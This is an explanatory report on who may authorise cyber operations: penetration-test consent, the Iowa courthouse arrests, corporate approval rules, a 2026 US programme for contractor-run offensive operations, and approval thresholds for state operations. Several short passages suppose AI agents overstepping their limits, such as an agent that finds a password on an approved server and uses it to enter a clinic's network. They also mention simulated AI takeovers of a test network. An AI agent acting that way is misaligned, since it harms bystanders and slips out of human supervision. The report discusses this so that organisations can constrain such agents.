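The owner of an online shop can easily overlook the third party that hosts it, because the shop seems like the owner's own system. The large cloud providers generally let customers test the systems they rent, but forbid some methods, such as flooding a service with traffic. Smaller hosts may require notice or not allow testing.

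Each owner's authorised representative should then sign a written consent that names the testers and the dates. The scope should list the network addresses, accounts and buildings that the testers may enter. Everything else should be off limits. If the testers find a connection to a system that isn't on the list, they should stop and ask.

The consent should also describe forbidden actions in practical terms, such as that testers may not restart production machines, alter customer records or read personal messages. A general instruction like "do no harm" doesn't help a tester decide whether to restart a server. The consent should specify testing hours too. The manufacturer might allow attacks on its office network at any time, but on factory equipment only when the production line is idle. Both sides need an emergency contact who will answer the phone throughout those hours, can confirm that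 the test is genuine and has the power to stop it.

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), published by the US standards agency NIST in 2008, covers most of what a company can authorise on its own. Under the guide, management must approve a test in writing during the planning phase, before any testing begins. The guide's template for rules of engagement also covers how testers will handle the data they find and what they will do if the test causes an incident. At a minimum, the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management should sign the rules.

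The guide is old and assumes that a person is carrying out the test. A person who notices a hospital's name on a login page will probably hesitate, even if the address is on the list. A company that uses an agent should not rely on it to do the same, and should also enforce the scope on the network.

The European Union also involves a public authority in testing important financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms that the authorities select must normally undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. They work on live systems, and detailed rules in force since July 2025 require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks.

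The firm proposes which critical functions to test, its management body approves the scope, and the authority must then validate it. A small control team within the firm runs the test and keeps it secret from the firm's defenders. The team's leader can suspend the test if it risks causing serious damage.

The authority's validation mainly stops a bank from leaving its weakest systems out of the test. It doesn't replace an outside supplier's consent. If a supplier runs some of the systems, the bank has to arrange for the supplier to take part and remains responsible for complying with the rules.

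### The Iowa courthouse

A case from Iowa shows what can happen when consent comes from the wrong body, or from only one of the bodies that must give it. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the firm Coalfire Labs to test its security. The work included five court buildings, according to Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*. The testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, had written authorisation. Their rules of engagement allowed them to pick locks as long as they caused no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

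On the night of 11 September, De Mercurio and Wynn went into the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited there for the police, as they recall in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). Six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff arrived and had them arrested. De Mercurio and Wynn say the sheriff did not tell the magistrate the next morning that the state had hired them.

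The two men spent about 20 hours in jail and faced felony burglary charges. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing and later dropped them. Meanwhile, the Judicial Branch confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but denied intending the work to include "the forced entry into a building", as quoted in SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*.

The testers sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled on 21 January 2026 for $600,000. Their lawyer called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch, and noted that the Judicial Branch was immune from suit (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*).

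The Judicial Branch could consent to an attack on its own records and computers, but it did not control the county's building. The testers regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. The settlement does suggest that the county did not want to defend the arrests at trial, but no court ruled on whether the state's consent allowed them to enter a county courthouse at night.

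A second signature, from someone at the county, would probably have prevented this. The Judicial Branch reasonably wanted to keep the test secret from law enforcement so that the results would be realistic, but it could have told one senior county official in confidence. It should also have read its own rules of engagement more carefully, since they allowed lockpicking.

The same thing can easily happen with computers. A parent company may authorise a test of a subsidiary's network without realising that a joint-venture partner controls part of it. If an agent finds a working password there, nobody is present to confront it, and it may carry on for hours before the partner notices.

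### Who signs for the company

Even when the company controls a system, the person signing must have the right to consent on its behalf. Most large companies already record who can make which decisions in a document usually called a schedule of delegated authority. It starts with matters reserved to the board, such as buying another company or approving the annual budget. The board delegates most other decisions to the chief executive, who delegates some of them further down, with a limit for each position.

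At the manufacturer, for instance, a department head might be able to commit $50,000 and the finance director $1 million, while anything larger goes to the board. Payments above a certain size need two signatures. Nobody may approve their own request or split a large purchase into smaller ones to stay under a limit. The schedule also lists who signs when the usual person is away.

Much of this works for cyber operations on the company's own systems. The head of security, who wants the test, should not be the only person to approve it. Two signatures are useful if the signatories know different things, so a security engineer might sign alongside the manager whose production line would stop if the test went wrong. The rule against splitting is particularly important with agents. Scanning a server, trying a password and copying a configuration file may each look minor but together can amount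 to taking over a network, so the approver should consider the whole operation.

The spending limits themselves don't carry over to cyber operations. The AI takeovers of AISI's simulated network cost little enough for almost any manager to approve as an expense, but an attack on a live network that cost the same could stop a factory. Approval limits for cyber operations should depend on what the operation could damage and whether the company could repair it.

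Spending rules also depend on the company being able to correct mistakes itself. If a manager signs a contract above their approval limit, the board can often ratify it afterwards, and the loss falls mainly on the company. The board cannot ratify a break-in at another firm, because it has no right to consent on that firm's behalf. A manager's apparent authority can sometimes bind the company to a contract with a supplier, but it cannot authorise hacking someone's computer, because the owner has not agreed to anything.

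A schedule of decision rights should say that nobody in the company can approve an operation on a third party's systems without the owner's consent or a government's authority. Listing such operations as a matter reserved to the board would suggest that the board can approve them on its own.

### Emergencies on the company's own network

A company has a lot of freedom to decide in advance how it will act within its own network. On 30 November 2026 the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against automated attacks. According to MeriTalk, the campaign advises them to decide who can act in an emergency and to be ready to cut off an attacker who has taken over an account. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) describes the campaign as a response to tools such as ARTEX.

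The 2015 guidance from the Department of Justice is still a good starting point for the details. It recommends that a response plan name the person responsible for each part of the response, explain how to reach that person at any hour and name a substitute. It also recommends exercises to check that people understand their roles. Its steps for limiting damage include blocking or rerouting traffic, closing the ports that an intruder is using and isolating part of the network.

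A company can approve such steps in advance through a standing authorisation, which covers a defined class of actions. The manufacturer might let the night-shift analyst disable any employee's account or disconnect any office computer without asking. Disconnecting the production line could require approval from the plant manager or a named deputy, with the analyst allowed to go ahead if neither answers within ten minutes. The company should set that time limit by comparing the cost of a needless shutdown with the damage an intruder could do while the analyst waits.

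Blocking an intruder at once limits the damage, but watching for a while may reveal where the attack comes from and how far it has spread. The Department of Justice accepts either course. The company should give someone the right to choose, or an analyst may block the intruder while a colleague is still trying to watch. Whoever acts should also avoid deleting files that investigators may need.

In the United States, a company can typically lawfully monitor its own network in real time if its users have consented, so it should obtain that consent through login notices or workplace policies before an incident.

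The FBI's campaign also recommends human approval for important decisions by AI tools. This can conflict with its advice to defend at machine speed, since a person may take longer to approve a step than an attacker needs to get past it. The company can largely avoid the conflict by having a person approve routine containment steps beforehand and keeping live approval for steps that could stop the business. Reconnecting systems can usually wait for a person's approval, and the FBI advises checking that the systems are safe before reconnecting them.

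These emergency powers apply only within the company's network. If the analyst traces the stolen records to an outside server, the standing authorisation allows the analyst to block traffic to that server, save the evidence and call the police, but not to log in and inspect it.

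## How a company can act under government authority: the US programme of August 2026

A US company can lawfully take part in breaking into someone else's server only if it is a government operation and the company works under government control. President Trump's memorandum of 12 August 2026 set up a programme for this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes it as a federal law enforcement programme that companies help carry out. The companies' legal protection depends on that description being accurate.

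The National Coordination Center (NCC), part of an interagency homeland security task force, runs the programme. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security each choose one of its two executive directors. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) expects the companies that join to be mostly defence and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialise in offensive work. A victim such as the manufacturer would more likely give information to one of these companies than join the programme.

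### One operation from start to finish

Suppose the manufacturer asks a security contractor for help with the server that holds its stolen records. The contractor must already be in the programme, which means it has passed vetting and signed a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The memorandum requires the two directors to set minimum standards in operating procedures. These standards must cover technical skill, secure premises, staff vetting and "proven performance of cyber operations". The last requirement probably favours existing contractors, because companies have rarely been able to run offensive operations lawfully except on behalf of a government. The procedures must also allow small companies to take part, and the government must reassess every company at least once a year.

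The manufacturer and the contractor then sign a commercial agreement, which the contractor must disclose to the NCC. Under it, the manufacturer can share threat information it collected in the normal course of business, such as its server logs and the criminals' messages. Public agencies, from federal departments to local governments, can also make agreements with the contractor and point it towards threats. However, the memorandum gives the manufacturer no new protection if sharing the information breaks a promise to its customers or waives legal privilege. A 2015 information-sharing law might help, but Cooper and Chertoff reported in September that Congress seemed likely to extend it only until 11 December.

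Next, the contractor writes an operations package, which the directors will read before deciding. The procedures must provide standard templates for surveillance and effects operations. The memorandum doesn't define a package, so it is unclear whether one could cover a single server or everything a criminal group uses. In this case the contractor should start with a surveillance-only package, to find out who owns the server and whether the criminals keep other copies.

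The package then goes through deconfliction, in which officials check it against the operations and interests of other agencies. For example, the FBI may be about to charge the criminals, or an intelligence agency may be reading their messages on the targeted server. The State, Treasury, Defense and Justice Departments take part, along with the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement. A classified annex governs deconfliction and how officials confirm that the target is a criminal group, so the public can't tell whether an objection from one agency blocks an operation or only delays it.

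The Justice Department reviews any operation that is directed at an American or otherwise affects the government's obligations under the Constitution, federal law or international law. If an operation needs a judge's permission, the government must get it before the directors approve the operation. The stolen records may well describe American customers, so the lawyers would have to decide whether the contractor can copy them without a warrant.

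The two directors must coordinate before either approves the operation, but the memorandum is less clear on whether both have to agree. One passage lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other. Another requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every package and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. In an article for Aspen Digital, Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, takes this to mean that both must approve. The memorandum has no rule for disagreements between the directors, so the contractor would be wise to wait for written approval from both.

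Once it has written approval, the contractor carries out the operation on the government's behalf. The procedures must ensure the government's "complete oversight and control", but the memorandum doesn't explain what an official has to do while the operation is running. Someone could watch every command with a hand on the stop button, or could simply read a report the next day. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, supports the programme but listed this among his open questions, according to CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?*

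Afterwards the contractor reports what it did and what it learned about the criminals. It must also notify the NCC immediately if it discovers an imminent attack on US critical infrastructure.

| Step | What the memorandum fixes | What it leaves to the procedures or does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and contract | A contract with Justice or Homeland Security; reassessment at least yearly | Minimum standards |
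| Threat information | Who may supply it; disclosure of agreements to the NCC | How and when to disclose them |
| Operations package | Review of every package by the directors | Templates; how much one package may cover |
| Deconfliction | Which parts of government take part | The workflow, which must follow the classified annex |
| Choice of target | Foreign criminal groups only | How officials confirm this, also under the annex |
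| Legal review | Any necessary authorisation comes before approval | How the Justice Department carries out the review |
| Coordination | The directors coordinate before approval | What happens if they disagree |
| Written approval | Approval and direction before any action | How long an approval lasts |
| Execution | Federal supervision and control | What supervision consists of |
| Reporting | Immediate notice of certain dangers and mistakes | Content and timing of routine reports |

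No operation may be approved unless it complies with the procedures, so the programme can't lawfully start until they exist. The memorandum sets no deadline for deciding on a package. It directs the NCC to use automation where appropriate, which could speed up drafting and checking, but the directors must still review every package. That requirement would be difficult to reconcile with a Grade 4 agent, which chooses its own targets.

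### Limits on targets and effects

The directors may not approve an operation that results in a "Critical Outcome". The memorandum defines this as an action likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law.

This is a high threshold. An operation with a one-in-ten chance of killing a hospital patient might not meet it, because death would not be likely. Wiping a hosting company's servers might not meet it either, because that could ruin hundreds of businesses without seriously injuring anyone. The directors should treat both as serious, although the definition of a Critical Outcome may not stop them from approving either.

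As Cooper and Chertoff point out, the memorandum does not say whether anyone else may approve a Critical Outcome. It seems more likely that the programme excludes these operations altogether than that it leaves their approval to officials above the directors, such as the attorney general or the President. Every package needs the directors' written approval, and they can't give it for a Critical Outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) also describes these operations as excluded, so a company should assume that they are forbidden.

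If a company comes to believe during an operation that a Critical Outcome may follow, it must notify the NCC immediately. The memorandum doesn't expressly require the company to stop, so the directors should include an instruction to stop in every approval.

The memorandum requires a company to stop an operation when it finds that its activity has gone beyond the approval, for example by entering a computer in the United States. The company must also carry out "minimization procedures" (which generally means limiting what it keeps and shares about people it should not have been collecting on) and notify the NCC, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all concern Americans or systems in the United States, but the rule covers any activity outside the approval, so it should also protect a clinic in Poland. The memorandum doesn't specify who may let the operation resume.

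The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests. Such groups are presumed to be independent of any state, so a group is off limits only if clear intelligence shows that it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under the direction of one. A gang that takes money from a state, or does occasional jobs for one, is therefore still a permitted target. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes the memorandum as expressly forbidding operations against state-associated groups, but the prohibition in the text is narrower.

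The memorandum doesn't define "cyber-enabled crime" either. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists ransomware, phishing, sextortion and economic espionage among common examples of it. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, could not rule out surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence US politics, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

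The departments may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. A ten-person firm might struggle to raise that sum, so the bond could keep out some of the small companies that the programme is supposed to attract. It may also do little to deter a large defence contractor from breaking its contract, because a company of that size would hardly miss the money.

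### The exemption for law enforcement

The CFAA would ordinarily make the contractor's break-in a crime. The government appears to rely on an exemption in 18 U.S.C. § 1030(f) for any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The argument is that a company working for an agency, on its written instructions and under its supervision, is carrying out the agency's activity rather than its own. This would explain why the memorandum describes what the programme does as investigatory, protective or intelligence operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement".

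This is a reasonable argument. Agencies have long used contractors, and it would be strange if an FBI employee could lawfully type a command but a contractor working beside them under the same orders could not. However, the exemption mentions only agencies, and no court has directly decided whether it protects a private company working for one. The argument is also weaker if the contractor works in its own office and chooses its own methods, and the government sees the work only after it is finished.

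The activity must also be "lawfully authorized", and the exemption doesn't supply that authority. Bailey told the Institute for Security and Technology's panel that the memorandum creates no new authorities and can't override the CFAA or the surveillance laws. The Justice Department or Homeland Security therefore needs its own legal basis for entering the server. CSIS notes that US offensive operations have traditionally relied on the laws governing the military (title 10) or intelligence (title 50). The FBI and Homeland Security's intelligence office have some authority under title 50 but none under title 10. The government can probably justify reading files on a foreign server more easily than wiping them.

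US law enforcement has usually disrupted criminal networks under a court order or by working with foreign partners who acted in their own countries. Courts have therefore had little reason to interpret the exemption. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 keeps to the older approach by using court-authorised tools in its own programme of remote operations, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. The memorandum requires a judge's approval only where other law already does.

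### What a company risks

Even if the exemption applies, it only removes liability under the CFAA. The states have their own computer crime laws. The Supreme Court's decision in *In re Neagle* protects federal officers from state prosecution for doing their duty, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to a contractor. The US government also can't give the company immunity in the country where the server is, so its staff might risk prosecution if they travel abroad.

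The server's owner or another bystander could also sue. Government contractors have sometimes shared the government's immunity from such claims. But according to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court recently held in a case involving the contractor Fluor that contractors can't claim this immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) give a similar warning in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*. The memorandum doesn't promise to cover a company's legal costs, and the company would need to ask its insurer whether its policy still applies.

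A company may lose legal powers by joining the programme. Bailey said that some laws let communications providers take steps to protect themselves, but that a provider may not be able to use those powers while acting for the government. He concluded that participants are "buying a lot of risk without much protection".

Agents make this worse. Suppose the directors let the contractor copy files from one server, and its agent finds a password there and uses it to enter a clinic's network. The contractor would struggle to rely on the exemption or the government's immunity, because the directors never approved that entry. It might avoid a conviction because it didn't intend to enter the clinic's network, but the clinic could still try to sue it for negligence. Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent that gets around its limits is by definition outside government supervision. Crowell & Moring's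 *License to Hack* warns that such agents could cost companies their bonds or expose them to lawsuits "at machine speed".

A company that wants to use an agent should therefore ask for an approval that names the agent and lists the systems it may reach, and then enforce that list on the network. The company's duty to stop begins only when it discovers the problem, so the duty does little to protect the clinic if nobody is monitoring the agent.

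### The case for private operations

The best argument for the programme is that the government can't deal with all cybercrime by itself. CSIS cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States over $20 billion a year. Companies have skilled staff and often see an attack first, while the government has the legal powers. Redbord says the memorandum combines the two.

Joshua Steinman, a former White House cybersecurity official, sees the programme as a step towards "parity" with China and Russia. He expects government personnel to keep the most sensitive work and leave the easier criminal targets to companies. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* suggests the programme could be more efficient than the current system of narrow court approvals. Officials also hope to deter criminals. Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security said the long-term goal was to "terrify those who would target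 Americans", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Deterrence is the weakest of these arguments. A criminal who loses a server can usually rent another the same afternoon, and arrests are rare in countries that tolerate criminal groups. The argument about capacity is much stronger, particularly for fraud gangs too small to interest an intelligence agency.

CSIS supports the programme with reservations. It recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which seems sensible because taking money from a wallet is less likely to hurt a bystander than disabling a server. CSIS also wants plans to protect participants' employees, because the programme's targets could include drug cartels. Before the memorandum appeared, Defense One (2026) reported that many federal contractors backed a larger private role but had questions about where defence ended and offence began.

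### The case against

Lynch's main objection is that approving an operation isn't the same as supervising it. When something goes wrong, the company has to notice the mistake, stop and report itself. He compares the programme to privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack their enemies. In 1776 the Continental Congress required privateers to post bonds of $5,000, or $10,000 for larger vessels. Lynch regards the programme's bond as a sign that the government doesn't fully control the companies it is hiring.

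The comparison is useful but goes a little too far. As Lynch acknowledges, a privateer could hunt any enemy ship and keep what it captured, whereas a participating company needs written approval for each package. This difference would largely disappear if the directors began approving very broad packages, or if officials eventually tired of the paperwork and told companies to do what they thought best, a possibility the security researcher Robert Graham raises.

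Lynch would reserve offensive operations for federal employees. He points out that international police operations have already dismantled the infrastructure of groups such as Hive and LockBit with warrants, help from allies and private expertise. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, is more sympathetic to the programme but wanted courts to oversee it, as they do when companies take down criminal infrastructure.

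The two sides also disagree about attribution, or identifying who is behind an attack. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox called it "farcical" to think that companies could do this better than the National Security Agency. Garcia worries that pressure to attribute attacks quickly could lead a company to hit a foreign government by accident. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer argues that the presumption rewards companies for knowing as little as possible about their targets. He also expects criminals who notice the intrusion to claim they work for a state.

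A company may know very well which server attacked its customers, as supporters say, without knowing who gives the criminals their orders. A company that hopes to be paid for an operation also has little reason to look for evidence that would rule the operation out. CSIS warns that separating criminals from state actors can take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have gone. The presumption avoids that delay but makes mistakes more likely.

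A better solution would be for the intelligence agencies to search their records for links to a state before the directors approve a package. CSIS suggests going further and giving companies a list of permitted targets. That would let the people with the best information choose the targets, though it would limit companies to groups the government already knows about.

Speed is a similar problem. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology wants more operations against criminals, but doesn't want a company to ruin a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment. The checks that prevent this take up much of the time that companies were supposed to save. The programme would probably be too slow for the manufacturer, whose customers' records could appear online tomorrow. It is better suited to a long campaign against the group responsible.

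### Progress since August

The operating procedures were due on 11 October 2026. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and that payment and protections for companies remained unresolved. The memorandum doesn't require the government to publish the procedures or name the companies that join, and some details have to follow the classified annex, so the procedures may exist even if no public document appears. A company considering the programme should ask to see them before signing anything.

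The government can't simply let companies work for nothing, because the Antideficiency Act generally stops federal agencies from accepting voluntary services. Large companies may stay away even if they are paid. Bailey, in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies able to act at scale will accept such poorly defined risks.

Congress could settle several of these questions by statute. One bill, from Representative David Schweikert, would let the President commission private companies to strike back at cybercriminals under letters of marque, the licences that privateers once carried. The bill had been in committee for a year when the memorandum appeared. CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. This protection would attract more companies, but it would also leave injured bystanders with nobody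 to sue, so Congress should combine it with a compensation fund.

CSIS also wants the White House and congressional leaders to agree on which committees will oversee the programme. The memorandum requires reports only within the executive branch. The first is due to the President's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director by 8 February 2027. According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), Trump removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director in November, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in until the Senate considers the nominee, Kirsten Davies.

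## Which operations need a higher approval

An approval threshold is the point above which a higher office must decide on an operation. If it is too low, ministers end up approving scans of login pages and soon stop reading the files properly, but if it is too high, a junior officer may be able to order an attack that blacks out a city. The threshold determines who decides, not whether the operation should go ahead. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes a former senior military lawyer describing the US rule for air strikes as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack".

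### Eight criteria

Suppose the manufacturer's government has agreed to act against the foreign server that holds the stolen records. Eight questions about the operation should determine who approves it, and a serious answer to any one of them should be enough to require higher approval. If officials averaged the answers, a junior officer could approve an attack on a hospital because it was brief and easy to reverse.

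The intended effect is the easiest to establish because the planner chooses it. Copying the stolen records might need only ordinary approval, but deleting them should need approval from one level higher, and wiping the whole server should need approval from higher still.

The kind of target can matter more than the effect. Restarting a machine that runs a criminal chat forum interrupts a few conversations, but restarting one that controls a water plant could interrupt the water supply. Hospitals, power grids and emergency services should be on a list of targets that always need senior approval. Protecting such targets has some international support. In a non-binding 2015 agreement, a UN group of government experts that included China and Russia said states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure or target cyber emergency responders, according to the Congressional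 Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024).

The diplomatic harm an operation may do depends partly on which country the target system is in. An agency that secretly breaks into a server in a friendly country may damage relations with that country, even though it could have asked the local police to seize the machine. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 directive usually called PPD-20, generally required consent from any country where the government expected effects. It also required consent from countries hosting the US computers used in the operation. An attack on a server in one country from a rented machine in another could therefore need both governments' consent.

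Effects on third parties are harder to predict. The criminals' server may also hold a dentist's appointment records. Malware that copies itself is riskier still. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Any tool that copies itself should need senior approval, because the planner can't list in advance the systems it will reach.

Reversibility depends on whether the agency can restore what it changed. *The Case for Cyber Pressure Against Venezuela* (Healey, 2026) describes a hypothetical operation in which the United States encrypts Venezuelan government systems and offers the key in return for concessions. The key would restore the files, but not a medical appointment that someone missed while the files were locked. *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026) reports that, after the blackout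 in Caracas on 3 January 2026, US officials said the operation had shown that the Pentagon could let power be restored as well as cut it. However, CyberScoop reports that photographs and videos suggest the operation was more complicated than a "precision cyberattack". A planner should test the restoration method before calling an effect reversible.

The risk of retaliation depends on who the target is and what they can do. A criminal group might publish the manufacturer's records at once, while a state might attack a power grid. An article in The Cipher Brief, written as advice to the President, warned that cyber conflict might resemble irregular warfare, in which more force makes the other side fight harder. It still supported letting lower levels approve more operations, provided the military had to keep reporting back to show improvement. It is sensible to introduce any threshold this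 way, starting low and raising it for units that do well.

An operation can also deprive the government of an intelligence source. Deconfliction may show that another agency is collecting information from the server. Wiping the server would end that collection, and even copying the records could alert the criminals to a flaw that the agency relies on elsewhere. The decision should then go to someone senior to both agencies, because neither is well placed to judge what the other would lose.

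Finally, the harm depends on how long the operation lasts. Disconnecting a telephone exchange for a minute may go unnoticed, while disconnecting it for a day could stop people calling an ambulance. Long operations also become riskier as the facts change. The criminals may give up the server in the second week, and the hosting company may then rent it to someone else.

### "Significant consequences"

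PPD-20 combined several of these criteria in one threshold. It required the President's specific approval for any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to result in "significant consequences". The White House defined these as any of the following:

- deaths
- significant retaliation against the United States
- significant property damage
- serious harm to US foreign policy
- serious harm to the US economy.

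The threshold applied to intelligence collection as well as to operations meant to cause damage. This was sensible, because a collection tool can crash a machine and its discovery can cause a diplomatic crisis. An approval system that sends every collection operation to a lower office would not account for either risk.

Under the definition, death and property damage count wherever they happen, but economic harm counts only if it affects the United States. An operation that bankrupted a foreign hosting company would need the President's approval only if it met another part of the definition, for example by seriously damaging U.S. relations with the company's home country.

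Under PPD-20, the head of the department or agency that would conduct the operation decided whether it was reasonably likely to have significant consequences. That official probably knew the operation well but also had a reason to keep the approval decision rather than refer it upward. PPD-20 is no longer in force, but its definition of significant consequences is still a useful starting point. An organisation that borrows it should have someone outside the operational team decide whether an operation meets the definition.

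### The use-of-force line

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. An operation that might count as force should therefore need approval from whoever can take the country to war. No treaty defines when a cyber operation counts as force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber activities would probably count if they proximately caused death, injury or significant destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service, his examples were triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam to cause flooding and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control.

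For less obvious cases, lawyers often turn to the *Tallinn Manual*, in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. *Elements of 'Use of Force'* lists the eight factors that the manual's second edition, published in 2017, gives for judging whether states are likely to regard an operation as force. These developed from seven factors proposed by the law professor Michael Schmitt, who put the line for force somewhere between economic coercion and armed force, according to the National Academies.

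| Factor | Makes "force" more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | People are hurt or property is destroyed | Minor inconvenience |
| Immediacy | Harm follows within minutes | Harm builds slowly, leaving time for diplomacy |
| Directness | The operation itself causes the harm | The harm depends on several later events |
| Invasiveness | The operator enters a well-secured system | The operator doesn't enter any system |
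| Measurability | Officials can count the damage | The damage is vague or disputed |
| Military character | The operation supports a military campaign | It has no military connection |
| State involvement | A state carries it out | A state has only loose links to those who do |
| Presumptive legality | It resembles nothing that the law usually allows | It resembles espionage or propaganda |

Severity is the most important factor. Physical harm to people or property is enough by itself, while minor inconvenience never is. The other factors help decide the cases in between, but the manual has no formula for combining them.

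An operation that froze a country's banks for a day would be one of those cases. It would be immediate and invasive but might not physically hurt anyone. *Elements of 'Use of Force'* argues that attacks on financial markets or the electricity grid probably fall outside the ban on the use of force because any physical harm is too indirect. Denmark, by contrast, does not rule out treating an operation as a use of force if it made a state's financial system malfunction and caused significant economic damage, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database of national positions. France and the Netherlands also accept that an operation without physical effects might be a use of force, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*.

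States haven't settled the legal status of temporary effects either. When North Korea jammed GPS signals, South Korea complained to the Security Council that the jamming was a provocation and threatened its security. But it did not invoke the ban on the use of force or its right to self-defence.

The manual is an academic work, and its factors may change in the third edition, which the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said was planned for 2027. Meanwhile, an operation should need the highest approval if the target state could reasonably call it a use of force, because that state will decide how to respond.

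The use-of-force threshold is much too high to be the only trigger for higher approval. Espionage generally doesn't cross it, and wiping a small company's servers probably doesn't either. If a government required ministers to approve only uses of force, it would leave most offensive cyber operations to junior staff.

### Counting expected deaths

Armed forces have also tried numerical limits. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, a US drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer refused to allow a strike because unidentified people were around him. US Central Command later set numerical limits, partly so that commanders could settle such arguments quickly, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel quoted by Defense Daily.

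The limit became known as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than this number, the commander needed approval from a higher office. The figures below come from Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News, Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), the Los Angeles Times (2017) and Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

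| Strikes | Expected civilian deaths allowed without higher approval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US in Iraq, 2003 | About 30 | Salon |
| US in Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| US in Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |
| US against Islamic State, most targets until late 2016 | 0 | Defense Daily |
| US in Iraq, 2016 | Reportedly 5 | BuzzFeed News |
| Israel in Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20, for mid-ranking officers | Ynet |

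The American figures for 2016 differ partly because each operation could have its own value. The value could also depend on the target. Gersten said it was typically zero for a low-level commander but would be 30 for Osama bin Laden.

One criticism is that the higher approval meant little. Gersten recalled that when he asked his superiors for permission to exceed the limit, he got it "100 times out of 100". In 2003 officials eventually approved every target above the limit except two buildings that housed foreign journalists, according to Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting. This doesn't prove that the limit was useless, since commanders may have asked only when they had a strong case, but an approver who never refuses should at least have to explain why.

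The estimates were also unreliable. Garlasco said planners in 2003 relied on old census figures, and that the Pentagon never compared expected deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one tool because so many things affect civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who helped write a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said predicted and actual damage differed, and that the Pentagon needed statistics to correct its tools.

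Other critics thought the numbers were too strict. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. An enemy that knows the limit can also keep civilians nearby to deter strikes. The choice of number was partly political. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times said the limit was zero in Afghanistan because civilian deaths harmed relations with the Afghan government.

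Supporters valued the number because it forced commanders to think about civilians at all. Chris Woods, whose organisation Airwars investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes. The Pentagon nevertheless dropped the values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. It later built a broader programme to reduce civilian harm. Such a programme is harder to defend than a crude number because it depends on having enough staff, and former staff say that about 90% of it has gone, according to Techdirt.

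### Numbers or descriptions

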